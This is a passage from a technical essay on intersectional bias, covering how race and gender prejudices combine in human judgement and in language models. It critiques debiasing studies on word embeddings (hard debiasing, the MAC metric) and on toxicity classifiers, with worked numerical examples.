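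Invisibility could affect research on generalised prejudice too. *Intersecting race and gender stereotypes* (2018) found that when stereotypes of Black men and of Black women were in the same statistical model, only those of Black men predicted prejudice, both in Britain and in the United States. Survey questions about how warmly people feel towards "Black people" may therefore mostly measure how they feel about Black men, and the correlation between their answers and sexism may provide little evidence about attitudes to Black women.

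In Petsko and Bodenhausen's lens account, a perceiver may see a Black woman as Black, as a woman or specifically as a Black woman, but mainly uses one of these lenses at a time. Hudson and colleagues explain that some lenses, such as gender, come to mind more easily than others. A perceiver can also use a lens because it suits the situation, as gender does in a conversation about childcare, or because it serves their goals. In the W. W. Norton chapter's example, people may see a South Asian woman mainly as South Asian when she is among other women, but mainly as a woman when among South Asian men.

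Connor and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment that supports this account. Participants evaluated white men more positively than Black women when researchers drew attention to race, but the preference reversed when researchers drew attention to gender. A single additive formula with fixed weights can't produce both results, though a separate formula for each situation can. In the competence preprint, emphasising race did not give Black women the advantage that Black men had, which is evidence against the account.

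People who each use only one lens can look additive as a group. Suppose that one employer attends only to gender and another only to race, whoever the candidate is:

| Employer | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends only to gender | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Attends only to race | 80 | 80 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 75 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 0 |

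If one employer penalises people only for race and another only for gender, the average across the two shows both penalties adding up exactly, although neither employer combines them. An interaction appears only if the category employers notice depends on the person they are judging, for example if they notice race in Black men but gender in Black women. The lack of interactions in Connor and colleagues' data is therefore compatible both with people weighing several categories at once and with a mixture of people who each attend to one.

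The lens account is hard to test because "Black woman" can be a lens of its own, so almost any result fits some choice of lens. For a serious test, researchers must state in advance which lens people will use. In the MOSAIC model, an association between Black people and masculinity strengthens or dilutes gender stereotypes. The model predicts what happens when race changes the meaning of gender, but perceivers don't always have both race and gender in mind.

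*An Integrative Framework of Intersectional Stereotyping*, published in December 2025, combines the two models to explain why people associate some Black targets with threat more than others. The lens account covers which category a perceiver notices, and MOSAIC covers which further associations that category brings. Together they imply that the stereotype of threat should be strongest when the perceiver attends to race and the target's other attributes fit the association with masculinity. It should be weaker if the perceiver sees the target mainly as a colleague or a parent, or if the target is a woman.

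### How often the sum is good enough

Social psychologists were testing whether biases add up long before most of them used the word "intersectionality". In crossed-categorisation experiments, a target can share two groups, one or none with the perceiver. Connor and colleagues cite 11 publications on such experiments as examples. Six contain results that fit a sum and six contain interactions, with one containing both. Brown and Turner predicted in 1979 that biases would add up, but they are among those who found an interaction. Of the six publications with interactions, four report extra disadvantages for targets who belonged to two outgroups, and two report extra advantages for targets who belonged to two favoured groups.

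A count like this can mislead in both directions. Small studies often miss real interactions, which makes addition look more successful than it is. They also produce some large interactions by chance, and these are easier to publish. The dominance experiment shows how much this can matter. The size of the departures from addition would be more informative than the number of significant ones, but few experiments have been large enough to measure it well.

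For overall evaluations, adding the separate effects of each category gives a reasonable first estimate, as long as those effects come from the same task and situation. Connor and colleagues' best data fit a sum in which each category has its own weight. Those weights change with what people notice, so combining a racial effect from one test with a gender effect from another would give poor predictions. Among the exceptions from implicit tests, Connor and colleagues cite a study in which adults associated Black men with weapons more than the sum predicted, and another in which children reacted more negatively to Black boys than it predicted.

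Adding up the effects of each category would fail more often for stereotypes, because a trait such as "slow" can be common for old women and almost absent for old Black women, even if people like both groups equally. The outcome is even less certain with a third category. *Are stereotypes of warmth and competence intersectionally complex?* considers gender, sexuality, ethnicity and religion, and notes that some studies with more than two categories found independent effects while others found complex combinations.

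Hiring experiments are closer to the decisions that affect people's lives. *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020) compared employers' responses to applicants from different racial and ethnic groups in five European countries, and examined how racial discrimination varied with gender and occupation. Occupation matters because a stereotype of masculinity could help an applicant for one job and harm the same applicant for another, and pooling all occupations could hide both effects. The problem of scale also applies to callback rates, since the same rates can fit an additive model but not a multiplicative one, or the reverse.

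Nearly everything known about combined groups concerns race and gender, usually in the United States. Hudson and colleagues cite a count from 2000 in which fewer than a fifth of psychological studies of race or racism also covered gender or women. Studies of other combinations are often small. Aufderheide (2025), in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Race and Sexual Orientation*, found distinctive stereotypes of Black lesbians in a sample of 125 students. Jones and Sasson (2025), in *Intersectional effects of race and gender on first impressions*, studied reactions to videos of 15 Black and 14 white autistic adults. *The gendered nature of Muslim and Christian stereotypes in the United States* notes that there has been little research on gender combined with religion.

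Results from one country may not hold in another even if the psychological process is the same. Gans and colleagues' explanation depends on how rare a category is, and being Arab is rare in the United States but common in Egypt. If they are right, Egyptians should stereotype an old Arab woman mainly as old.

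## Four meanings of "linear" and the step from people to models

Psychologists seldom confuse the question of how two prejudices correlate with the question of how race and gender combine in one judgement, because they use different data to study each. In machine learning, the word "linear" has made the two questions easy to confuse. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng and colleagues write that summing or averaging bias subspaces would be an option if biases were "linearly correlated". Because sums and averages performed poorly in their tests, they conclude that biases are "non-linearly correlated", but add that this needs more rigorous proof.

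This reasoning goes from a correlation to a geometric operation without explaining how one leads to the other. The phrase "biases are linearly related" can make at least four different claims:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Prejudices correlate across perceivers | People who are more sexist tend to be more racist |
| Effects add within a target | A Black woman's penalty is the penalty for gender plus the penalty for race |
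| A model encodes a category as a direction | Going from "he" to "she" changes an embedding in much the same way as going from "king" to "queen" |
| The subspace for a combined group is a sum or average | Adding the race direction to the gender direction gives the direction for Black women |

A correlation coefficient is linear in that it measures how closely points follow a straight line. Two prejudices would have a non-linear relationship if, for example, sexism rose with racism only among the most racist people. Knowing the shape of that curve would not help a programmer find the subspace for Black women.

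### Why none of these claims implies another

In the first section's invented offices, the penalties for gender and race either correlated perfectly and added up, or did neither. Changing only the penalties for Black women produces the other two combinations:

| Perceiver | White woman | Black man | Sum of the two | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Office A, Bob | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
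| Office A, Cem | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Office B, Dot | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Office B, Eli | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Office B, Fay | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

In office A, the penalties for gender and race still correlate perfectly, but Black women now lose more than the sum of the two. In office B, the two penalties are still uncorrelated, but Black women now lose exactly the sum.

More generally, suppose that each perceiver has a single level of hostility, g, and deducts g points from a white woman, 2g from a Black man and k × g from a Black woman. In points deducted, the interaction is:

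kg − g − 2g = (k − 3) × g

The penalties for gender and race correlate perfectly whatever k is. If k is 3, a Black woman loses the sum of the two penalties. If k is 5, as in office A, she loses more than the sum, and if k is 2, she loses as much as a Black man. A common factor behind all prejudices is therefore compatible with any interaction. If there is an interaction, it will be larger, in points, among more hostile people.

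The angle between two directions inside a model is also independent of how strongly the corresponding biases correlate across models. Suppose a model represents each job candidate by two numbers, one that is 1 for women and 0 for men, and one that is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. The gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0, 1), so they are at a right angle and their cosine is 0. Three such models might deduct 5, 10 and 15 points from a candidate's rating for being a woman, and 10, 20 and 30 for being Black. Their gender and race biases would correlate perfectly, even though the two directions are at a right angle in every model.

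Conversely, three other models could each put gender and race on the same line, so that the cosine is 1, and still give uncorrelated penalties. If the groups on that line are 1, 2 and 3 units apart for gender and 4, 2 and 4 units apart for race, and each unit adds one point to the penalty, the models give the same penalties as Dot, Eli and Fay.

Vectors that add up exactly can still lead to an interaction, because a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities in a final, non-linear step. For a choice between yes and no, the formula is:

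probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In this example, being a woman and being Black each lower the score by 1. The two jobs differ only in how likely the model is to recommend people in general.

| Candidate | Score, easy job | Probability of yes | Score, hard job | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| White woman | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Black man | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
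| Black woman | 0 | 50% | −2 | 12% |
| Interaction | 0 | −8 points | 0 | +8 points |

Someone who looked only at the probabilities would conclude that the model treats Black women worse than the sum predicts for the easy job and better for the hard one, even though the representation is the same in both cases.

The score in this formula is the logarithm of the odds, and some researchers analyse bias on that scale. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small models which of two first names fitted a sentence better, and estimated how race, gender, age and popularity changed the log-odds of each choice. They included no term for combinations such as older and female, so they assumed that the effects add on this scale and couldn't test whether they do.

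Ratings can also be additive when directions are not. Suppose the model has a third number, which is 1 only for Black women and represents associations such as hair weaves. The model then represents a Black woman as (1, 1, 1), while the sum of the gender and race directions is (1, 1, 0). If the rating does not depend on the third number, the gender and race penalties still add exactly. A model could also produce additive ratings from a lookup table, without any directions.

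The sum of two bias directions also depends on their signs, which are arbitrary. In the model with two numbers, (1, 0) for gender plus (0, 1) for race gives (1, 1), which points from a white man to a Black woman. But principal component analysis may give gender as (−1, 0). The sum is then (−1, 1), which points from a white woman to a Black man, at a right angle to the intended direction. Anyone who sums bias subspaces has to align the signs first.

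### The argument from people to models

Cheng and colleagues appealed to generalised prejudice in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, but they do not explain how a pattern among people would get into a model. The most natural argument is that human prejudices correlate, people write the text that models learn from, and models learn the associations in that text, so a model's biases correlate too.

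The premise about human prejudices is only partly true, because many prejudices correlate moderately with each other and some correlate negatively. The argument could therefore support at most a moderate correlation between some biases and a negative correlation between others.

The premise about authorship is true but omits that authors choose their subjects, whereas a survey asks every respondent about every group. Someone who despises both immigrants and gay people may write only about immigrants, and the text then contains no direct evidence that the two attitudes go together. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, add that online text rarely identifies its author's demographic group, and that text mentioning a group may well come from outsiders. They asked four models to answer as members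 of various groups, and compared the answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating them. When asked what it is like to be white, the models gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration, a model answering as someone with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the US-Mexican border.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to represent a group's own views, but it matters less for the argument about prejudice, which is largely about what outsiders think.

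Wang and colleagues also argue that training flattens differences within groups, because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. This part of their case is weaker, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 30% of authors in some context express a minority opinion, the ideal model gives that opinion a probability of 30%. Real models do give overly uniform answers, but the causes may be limited capacity, later training to make the model a helpful assistant, or the way software picks words from the probabilities.

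There is good evidence that models learn associations from text. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a way of speaking among young people in the Netherlands. All seven associated it with names that suggest a migration background. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the maximum), Gemma-3-12B scored 0.48 and Claude-4.5-sonnet 0.87. Part of this association may be accurate knowledge about who speaks Straattaal, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of prejudice.

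The effect of a text also depends on the model trained on it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned existing models on books and attributed their biases mainly to the books, since the models showed similar patterns. Yet after this training, Llama 3 70B referred less often to both Christianity and Islam, Gemini's associations with both religions increased, and Mixtral's associations increased for Christianity but decreased for Islam.

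The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were entirely true, because a model learns an average association for each group from how text describes it, while generalised prejudice is about how authors vary around those averages.

### What survives when a model learns from everyone

In two hypothetical countries, each author writes one sentence about immigrants and then one about gay people. In country A, half of the authors are hostile to both groups and the rest to neither. In country B, half are hostile only to immigrants and the rest only to gay people. The two prejudices correlate at 1 in country A and at −1 in country B, but in both countries half of the sentences about each group are hostile. A model that learned only these frequencies would acquire the same biases from either country.

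A model that uses context can also learn the correlation among authors, as a rule for predicting what the same author will write next. After a hostile sentence about immigrants, the sentence about gay people is always hostile in country A and never in country B. In a more realistic country, with a correlation of 0.45 and half of the sentences about each group hostile, the second sentence would be hostile in 0.5 + 0.45/2 = 72.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after a friendly sentence. Without a clue about the author, the prediction is 50% in all three countries.

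Whether covariance among authors carries over to models therefore depends on whether models infer who is speaking. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this inference with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, without author labels.

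Articles generated by the network mostly kept to one author's beliefs: 31% were consistent with the first set, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the authors who believed everything. A linear classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for authors who believed the first set, 89% of its output came from that set. Andreas argues that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, and that beliefs belong only to the author it is imitating at the time.

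Prejudice could work in the same way. Text hostile to immigrants may lead a model to predict that its author is also hostile to gay people, even if the model shows little hostility by default. Andreas acknowledges that real models do this less cleanly than the toy network, but text contains plenty of clues about its author. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo matched blog posts and emails to their authors better than older methods did, though all the models generally did worse with 20 candidates than with 10. Inferring an author's general outlook should be easier than identifying the author, since many authors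 share an outlook.

Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested more directly whether a model learns which attitudes go together. They asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects. For example, support for prioritising climate change correlated at 0.58 with the view that more guns are bad for society. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict their answer to another, covering every pair and every possible answer in 20,160 prompts. The correlations implied by its predictions matched the human ones with a correlation of 0.77. This fell only to 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, so the model was not just matching similar wording.

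GPT-4o's correlations were also far more extreme, clustering near −1 and 1, while the human ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Some of this difference comes from the method. Each correlation used only five predictions, one per possible answer, with almost no randomness. If the model predicts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the given answer goes from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.87, even though the prediction rises by only one point. People who give the same answer to one statement differ widely on the next, which lowers the human correlations. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o learned which attitudes go together, but a poor measure of how strongly it links them.

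### What counts as a perceiver

A correlation between prejudices requires many perceivers, but it isn't obvious what counts as a perceiver when the judge is a language model. Researchers could treat one model as a single perceiver, collect scores from a population of models, or have one model answer in the role of many different people. These approaches can give different results.

A single model has only one overall score for each bias, but Bhetwal and colleagues report correlations between biases within each of their models. In Phi-3.5-mini all the biases were strongly correlated, but in Qwen2.5-7B only some were, such as gender and race. Correlations within one model can only be calculated across names, sentences or responses, because the model stays the same. If the names that sound whitest also tended to be the most popular, a model's preferences for white and for popular names would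 correlate even if it had no general disposition towards bias.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare differences between people with changes within one person. Sometimes the two match, as in the example from *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, where taller people tend to be heavier and a growing child gains both height and weight. In other cases they differ. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research in which fear and avoidance correlated positively across people but negatively over time in a few individuals, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) recounts a 2003 argument by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden that a common factor may cause differences between people without having any causal role inside an individual.

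Debiasing changes one perceiver, so its side effects do not measure how biases correlate across perceivers. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* interprets spillover from gender and race to other categories as a sign that biases are probably "intrinsically correlated" in models. But a method that weakened all of a model's preferences would move every stereotype score towards the neutral value of 50, whatever the relationship between the biases. In the same experiments, the overall score of one small model, TinyBERT, fell from 58 to 46, so it ended up preferring anti-stereotypical sentences. Chand and colleagues often found that scores for untargeted categories got worse, which does not show that the biases are negatively correlated either.

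A population of models is the closest equivalent of a survey sample, since each model contributes one row of scores. But two biases can correlate across models for reasons unrelated to a prejudiced disposition, such as model size. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured how bias varied with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. When StereoSet items asked models to compare groups, the correlation with size was 0.69 for gender bias and 0.80 for racial bias. If size were the only link between the two biases, they would correlate at 0.69 × 0.80 = 0.55 across models, which is higher than most correlations between human prejudices. When the items presented groups in isolation, the correlations with size were 0.68 and 0.39, so the two biases would correlate at only 0.27. The test format could therefore double the apparent strength of generalised prejudice.

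Cheng and colleagues suggest another shared cause in their work on bias correlations. Developers who do nothing about one bias may tend to do nothing about the others. This too would produce a correlation across models, but one that reflects the developers' priorities rather than the prejudices of the people who wrote the text.

The studies also test few models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) has roughly the right kind of data, with scores for 12 models on 16 kinds of bias, and found that a model's scores varied sharply from one kind to another. But correlations across so few models are very imprecise. With 10 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.84, and models from the same company are not independent. The scores in both of these studies also measure how strongly a model distinguishes between groups, not which group it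 favours, so a model that favours men gets the same score as one that favours women to the same degree.

Researchers can also have one model answer as many people by including a different description of a person, called a persona, in each prompt. This can produce any number of rows, but they don't necessarily represent different perceivers. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), changing a persona's gender or ethnicity had almost no effect on answers to a questionnaire about diversity, while switching to another model had a large effect. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the simulated people all gave identical answers to eight of 27 questions, so those answers can't correlate with anything. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), simulated Europeans reflected the models' assumptions about their countries and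 barely matched individual attitudes.

The procedure can also create or remove correlations. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) points out that most studies put each question to the model separately. Among personas with the same description, the answers to different questions are then independent, so any correlation in the whole sample must come from differences between the descriptions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) correlated the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives. Correlations between group averages can be much higher than correlations between individuals, because averaging removes most of the variation within each group.

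When personas do differ, their opinions can be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave each persona a political party as well as demographic details, and found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people. The exaggeration was greatest in GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. These correlations describe how the model represents the public. A model could represent very accurately how prejudices go together in people and still treat every group equally when it isn't asked to play a persona.

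The right perceiver therefore depends on the purpose. A company that screens applications with one model and one fixed prompt needs to know the size of each bias and whether the biases interact. It would learn nothing about its own system from a correlation across models. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, correlations across contexts matter more, because a user's hostile remark about one group could make the model's next answer about another group more hostile.

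### Evidence for each claim

Researchers often support one of the four claims with evidence that bears on another:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudices correlate across perceivers | Scores that show which group each of many models favours, with controls for size and test format, or the same scores for one model in many contexts | A change in one bias after debiasing another |
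| Effects add within a target | One model's ratings of all four combinations of two groups, on a scale chosen in advance | A correlation between gender bias and racial bias |
| A model encodes a category as a direction | A direction that also separates new words, and output that changes when researchers move the representation along it | A direction from principal component analysis alone |
| The subspace for a combined group is a sum or average | A direction measured from text about the combined group, compared with the sum after aligning the signs | An interaction in the model's ratings |

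Principal component analysis returns a direction for any set of word pairs, even random ones, so finding a direction is not enough to show that a model represents or uses a concept. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. They found a single internal number that predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, which showed that the model represented the reviewer's attitude. When they fixed that number at a very high or very low value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly, so it also used this representation when writing.

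For sums and averages, a failed attempt at debiasing is hard to interpret. If bias against Black women remains after the summed subspace is removed, the model may represent them by more than a sum. But the signs could also have been misaligned, or the word lists could have given poor estimates of the gender and race directions.

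## The first direct tests in word embeddings and toxicity classifiers

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues published *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, which they described as the first systematic study of how reducing one bias affects others. It covered word embeddings and toxicity classifiers (programs that flag abusive comments). That October, Cheng and colleagues presented *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. It introduced JoSEC, a method meant to reduce several biases at once by removing a single direction from the embeddings.

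Both papers use static embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Current language models compute new numbers for a word in each context, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, although the problems of interpretation they raise remain.

### Hard debiasing

Both papers build on hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They studied embeddings trained on Google News that represent each word as 300 numbers. Subtracting these embeddings can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also pairs "computer programmer" with "homemaker". The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

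Hard debiasing has three steps. The first is to find the bias subspace from defining sets, which are small sets of words that differ mainly in social category, such as {she, he} and {woman, man}. The programmer calculates the average embedding of each set, subtracts it from each word in the set, and applies principal component analysis to all the differences. The first k components, b₁ to bₖ, span the bias subspace B. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs and found that one component explained most of the variance.

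The next step is to neutralise every word that should have nothing to do with the category, such as "nurse". If w is the word's embedding, its part inside the bias subspace is:

w_B = (w · b₁) b₁ + … + (w · bₖ) bₖ

The programmer subtracts this part and rescales what is left to length 1:

new w = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

The last step is to equalise words that do differ in the category, such as "she" and "he". Let μ be their average, μ_B the part of that average inside the bias subspace, and ν = μ − μ_B the part outside it. Each word in the set becomes:

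new w = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

"She" and "he" now have the same neutral part, ν, and differ only inside the bias subspace, where they lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Subtracting μ_B centres them. In the Google News embeddings, both "male" and "female" lie on the female side, perhaps because writers specify "male" mostly in phrases such as "male nurse". Without the centring, rescaling would give "male" and "female" the same embedding.

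Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, the first of which represents gender. "She" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the cosine between two words is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.936 with "she" and 0.6 with "he". Neutralising changes "nurse" to (0, 0.96) and rescales it to (0, 1). Its cosine is now 0.8 with both words. Equalising changes nothing because "she" and "he" are already symmetrical.

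This works for any neutralised word and any equalised pair. The difference between the equalised "she" and "he" lies entirely inside the bias subspace, where a neutralised word has no component, so the word is equally close to both. Equalising also erases some legitimate distinctions, such as the fact that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

### What MAC measures

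Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard debiasing to race and religion by using defining sets with more than two words. They also proposed the score that both 2022 papers use. It is called mean average cosine similarity, or MAC, although it measures distance:

MAC = average of 1 − cos(t, a)

Here t is a word for a group or its institutions, such as "church", "synagogue" or "mosque", and a is an attribute such as "violent" or "conservative". If there are several lists of attributes, the calculation averages within each list first. A MAC of 1 means that the vectors for the two kinds of words are at right angles on average, and Manzini and colleagues treat any move towards 1 as a reduction in bias. They trained embeddings on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. Hard debiasing raised MAC from 0.623 to 0.700 for gender,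 from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion.

In the two-number example, the distances of "nurse" from "she" and "he" are 0.064 and 0.4 before debiasing, so its MAC is 0.232. After hard debiasing, both distances are 0.2, and so is MAC. A lower MAC indicates more bias, so the score gets worse even though hard debiasing has removed the difference between the genders.

We can work out what MAC does respond to. If the group words are the equalised ones and the attribute w is neutralised, then:

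change in MAC = w_B · μ_B − (1/‖w − w_B‖ − 1) × (w − w_B) · ν

The first term depends on the average position of the groups inside the bias subspace. It is positive if the attribute points broadly the same way as that average. The second term comes from rescaling the attribute to length 1. Neither term contains the difference between "she" and "he". MAC therefore rises when debiasing removes something an attribute shares with the groups as a whole, and it doesn't measure whether the attribute was closer to one group than another.

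Bolukbasi and colleagues had already explained that that comparison is essential because the sign of bias is a word being closer to one group than to the other. "Nurse" being close to "woman" is not necessarily bias, since it is also fairly close to "man". Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) formalised the objection in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They distinguish skew, where a set of words leans towards one group on average, from stereotype, where different words lean towards different groups, and classify MAC as insensitive to both. An earlier version, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), gives an example in which "he" and "she" point in exactly opposite directions. If "secretary" has a cosine of 0.5 with "she", it has −0.5 with "he", and the average distance is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. The average would be 1 for any other word too, so MAC rates this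 embedding as perfectly fair.

We also can't tell from the baseline values which category has the most bias. Gender's 0.623 is much further from 1 than race's 0.892, but the lists for the two categories contain different words, and words such as "she" may be closer in topic to their attributes.

### Toxicity classifiers

The toxicity experiment in the first 2022 paper measured bias from two kinds of classifier error instead of using MAC. Cheng and colleagues took 403,957 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned, and trained a small neural network to predict the toxicity label. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. The researchers took the absolute difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, and added up these differences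 for both kinds of error.

To reduce a bias, they trained the classifier under a constraint that each group's false negative rate stay within 2 percentage points of the overall rate and its false positive rate within 3. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs, when the constraint covered one category at a time.

| Trained against | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total | Accuracy |
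|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 | 117.50 | 85.07% |
| Gender bias | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 | 79.86 | 89.83% |
| Racial bias | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 | 82.31 | 89.50% |
| Religious bias | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 | 104.20 | 89.36% |

Cheng and colleagues found that training against gender bias reduced religious bias almost exactly as much as training against religious bias did. Training against religious bias, however, left racial bias practically unchanged and made gender bias slightly worse. They concluded that the biases are positively correlated, although a correlation is the same in both directions and this effect was not.

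The spillover may occur partly because a comment can mention several groups. A comment about Black men belongs to both the gender and the race data, so a constraint on gender also changes how the classifier treats it. Comments that mention men (11.0%) or women (13.2%) are also more common in the data than comments that mention Black people (3.7%) or white people (6.2%), so a constraint on gender affects more of the training data than a constraint on race does.

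The constraints may also have made the classifier better or more cautious in general. About 11% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 89% of the time. The original classifier did worse than that, and all three constrained versions did slightly better. If a classifier flags fewer comments, its false positive rates fall for every group and the gaps between them tend to shrink. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose about as much with the religious constraint, which did not reduce racial bias.

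Cheng and colleagues also trained models against two or three biases at once. The model trained against all three had a total of 30.65, but this isn't directly comparable with 117.50 because they measured the joint models differently. They compared each group's error rate with the rate for its own category rather than the overall rate. For example, they compared the rate for Black people with the rate for all comments about race.

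The same classifier can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose its false positive rate is 10% overall, 26% for comments about Black people and 24% for comments about white people, with equally many comments about each group. The first measure compares each group's rate with the overall rate, giving differences of 16 and 14 points and a total of 30. The second compares them with the rate for race as a whole, 25%, giving differences of 1 point each and a total of 2. The second measure makes sense if the aim is to treat Black and white people equally, but a comparison with the original classifier requires its score on that measure, which Cheng and colleagues do not report.

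The joint scores are still comparable with each other:

| Trained against | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and racial bias | 6.98 | 8.28 | 22.13 | 37.40 |
| Gender and religious bias | 6.13 | 5.97 | 22.88 | 34.98 |
| Racial and religious bias | 4.44 | 5.98 | 22.37 | 32.79 |
| All three | 5.65 | 4.72 | 20.29 | 30.65 |

Among the three models trained against two biases, the best score for each category came from the model that was not trained on it. The margins for race and religion are tiny, but if the constraints were responsible for the low scores, the model not trained on a category should usually score worst on it. The model trained against all three biases has the lowest total, 2.14 below the next best, but that margin is hard to attribute to joint training because training on a category gave no visible advantage in the other models.

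Cheng and colleagues then examined combined groups. The model trained against all three biases wrongly flagged comments about Black men more often than comments about men or about Black people, and comments about white men more often than comments about men or about white people. They interpreted this as a larger bias against combined groups. But two separate biases can also add up to a higher rate than either group's alone, and they did not calculate an additive prediction. It is also unclear why a bias against people who are disadvantaged twice would appear for white men. Comments that mention both race and gender may just be more heated, since people had also labelled a higher proportion of them as toxic.

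### Why the order of debiasing seemed to matter

In word embeddings, the same paper reported negative correlations. Cheng and colleagues applied hard debiasing for one category and then for another, with two components per category, on the Reddit corpus that Manzini and colleagues had used. Debiasing for race alone gave a MAC of 0.925 for race. When they debiased for gender first and race second, it was only 0.892, exactly the value before any debiasing. The other combinations followed the same pattern:

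| Category measured | Original | Debiased alone | Second, after either other category | Last, after both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 after race, 0.654 after religion | 0.655 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.892 after gender, 0.889 after religion | 0.891 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 after gender, 0.865 after race | 0.865 |

They attributed this to the bias subspaces lying in "opposite directions", so that the removals cancel each other out. But subspaces can't lie in opposite directions, because a line through zero extends both ways. The angle between two subspaces is never more than 90 degrees (*Reasoning about Linguistic Regularities in Word Embeddings using Matrix Manifolds*, 2015).

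The results also don't seem to reflect relationships between particular biases. If gender and race were related differently from gender and religion, it should matter which category was debiased first. For gender and religion it made no difference to three decimal places, and for race the difference was 0.003. A second earlier round of debiasing did not lower the score further. The score fell because some debiasing had already happened, whichever category it targeted.

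Geometry can produce a real order effect, but not the one in the published results. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so their cosine is 0.6. A word that is already neutral for gender is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting its component along the race direction, which is 0.48, leaves (−0.288, 0.216, 0.8). The first number is no longer zero, so debiasing for race has given the word a gender component again, −0.33 after rescaling. This damages the category debiased first, whereas in the published results the first category kept its gain and the later ones lost out. When Cheng and colleagues debiased for religion, race and gender in that order in the JoSEC paper, religion still had a MAC of 0.937 at the end.

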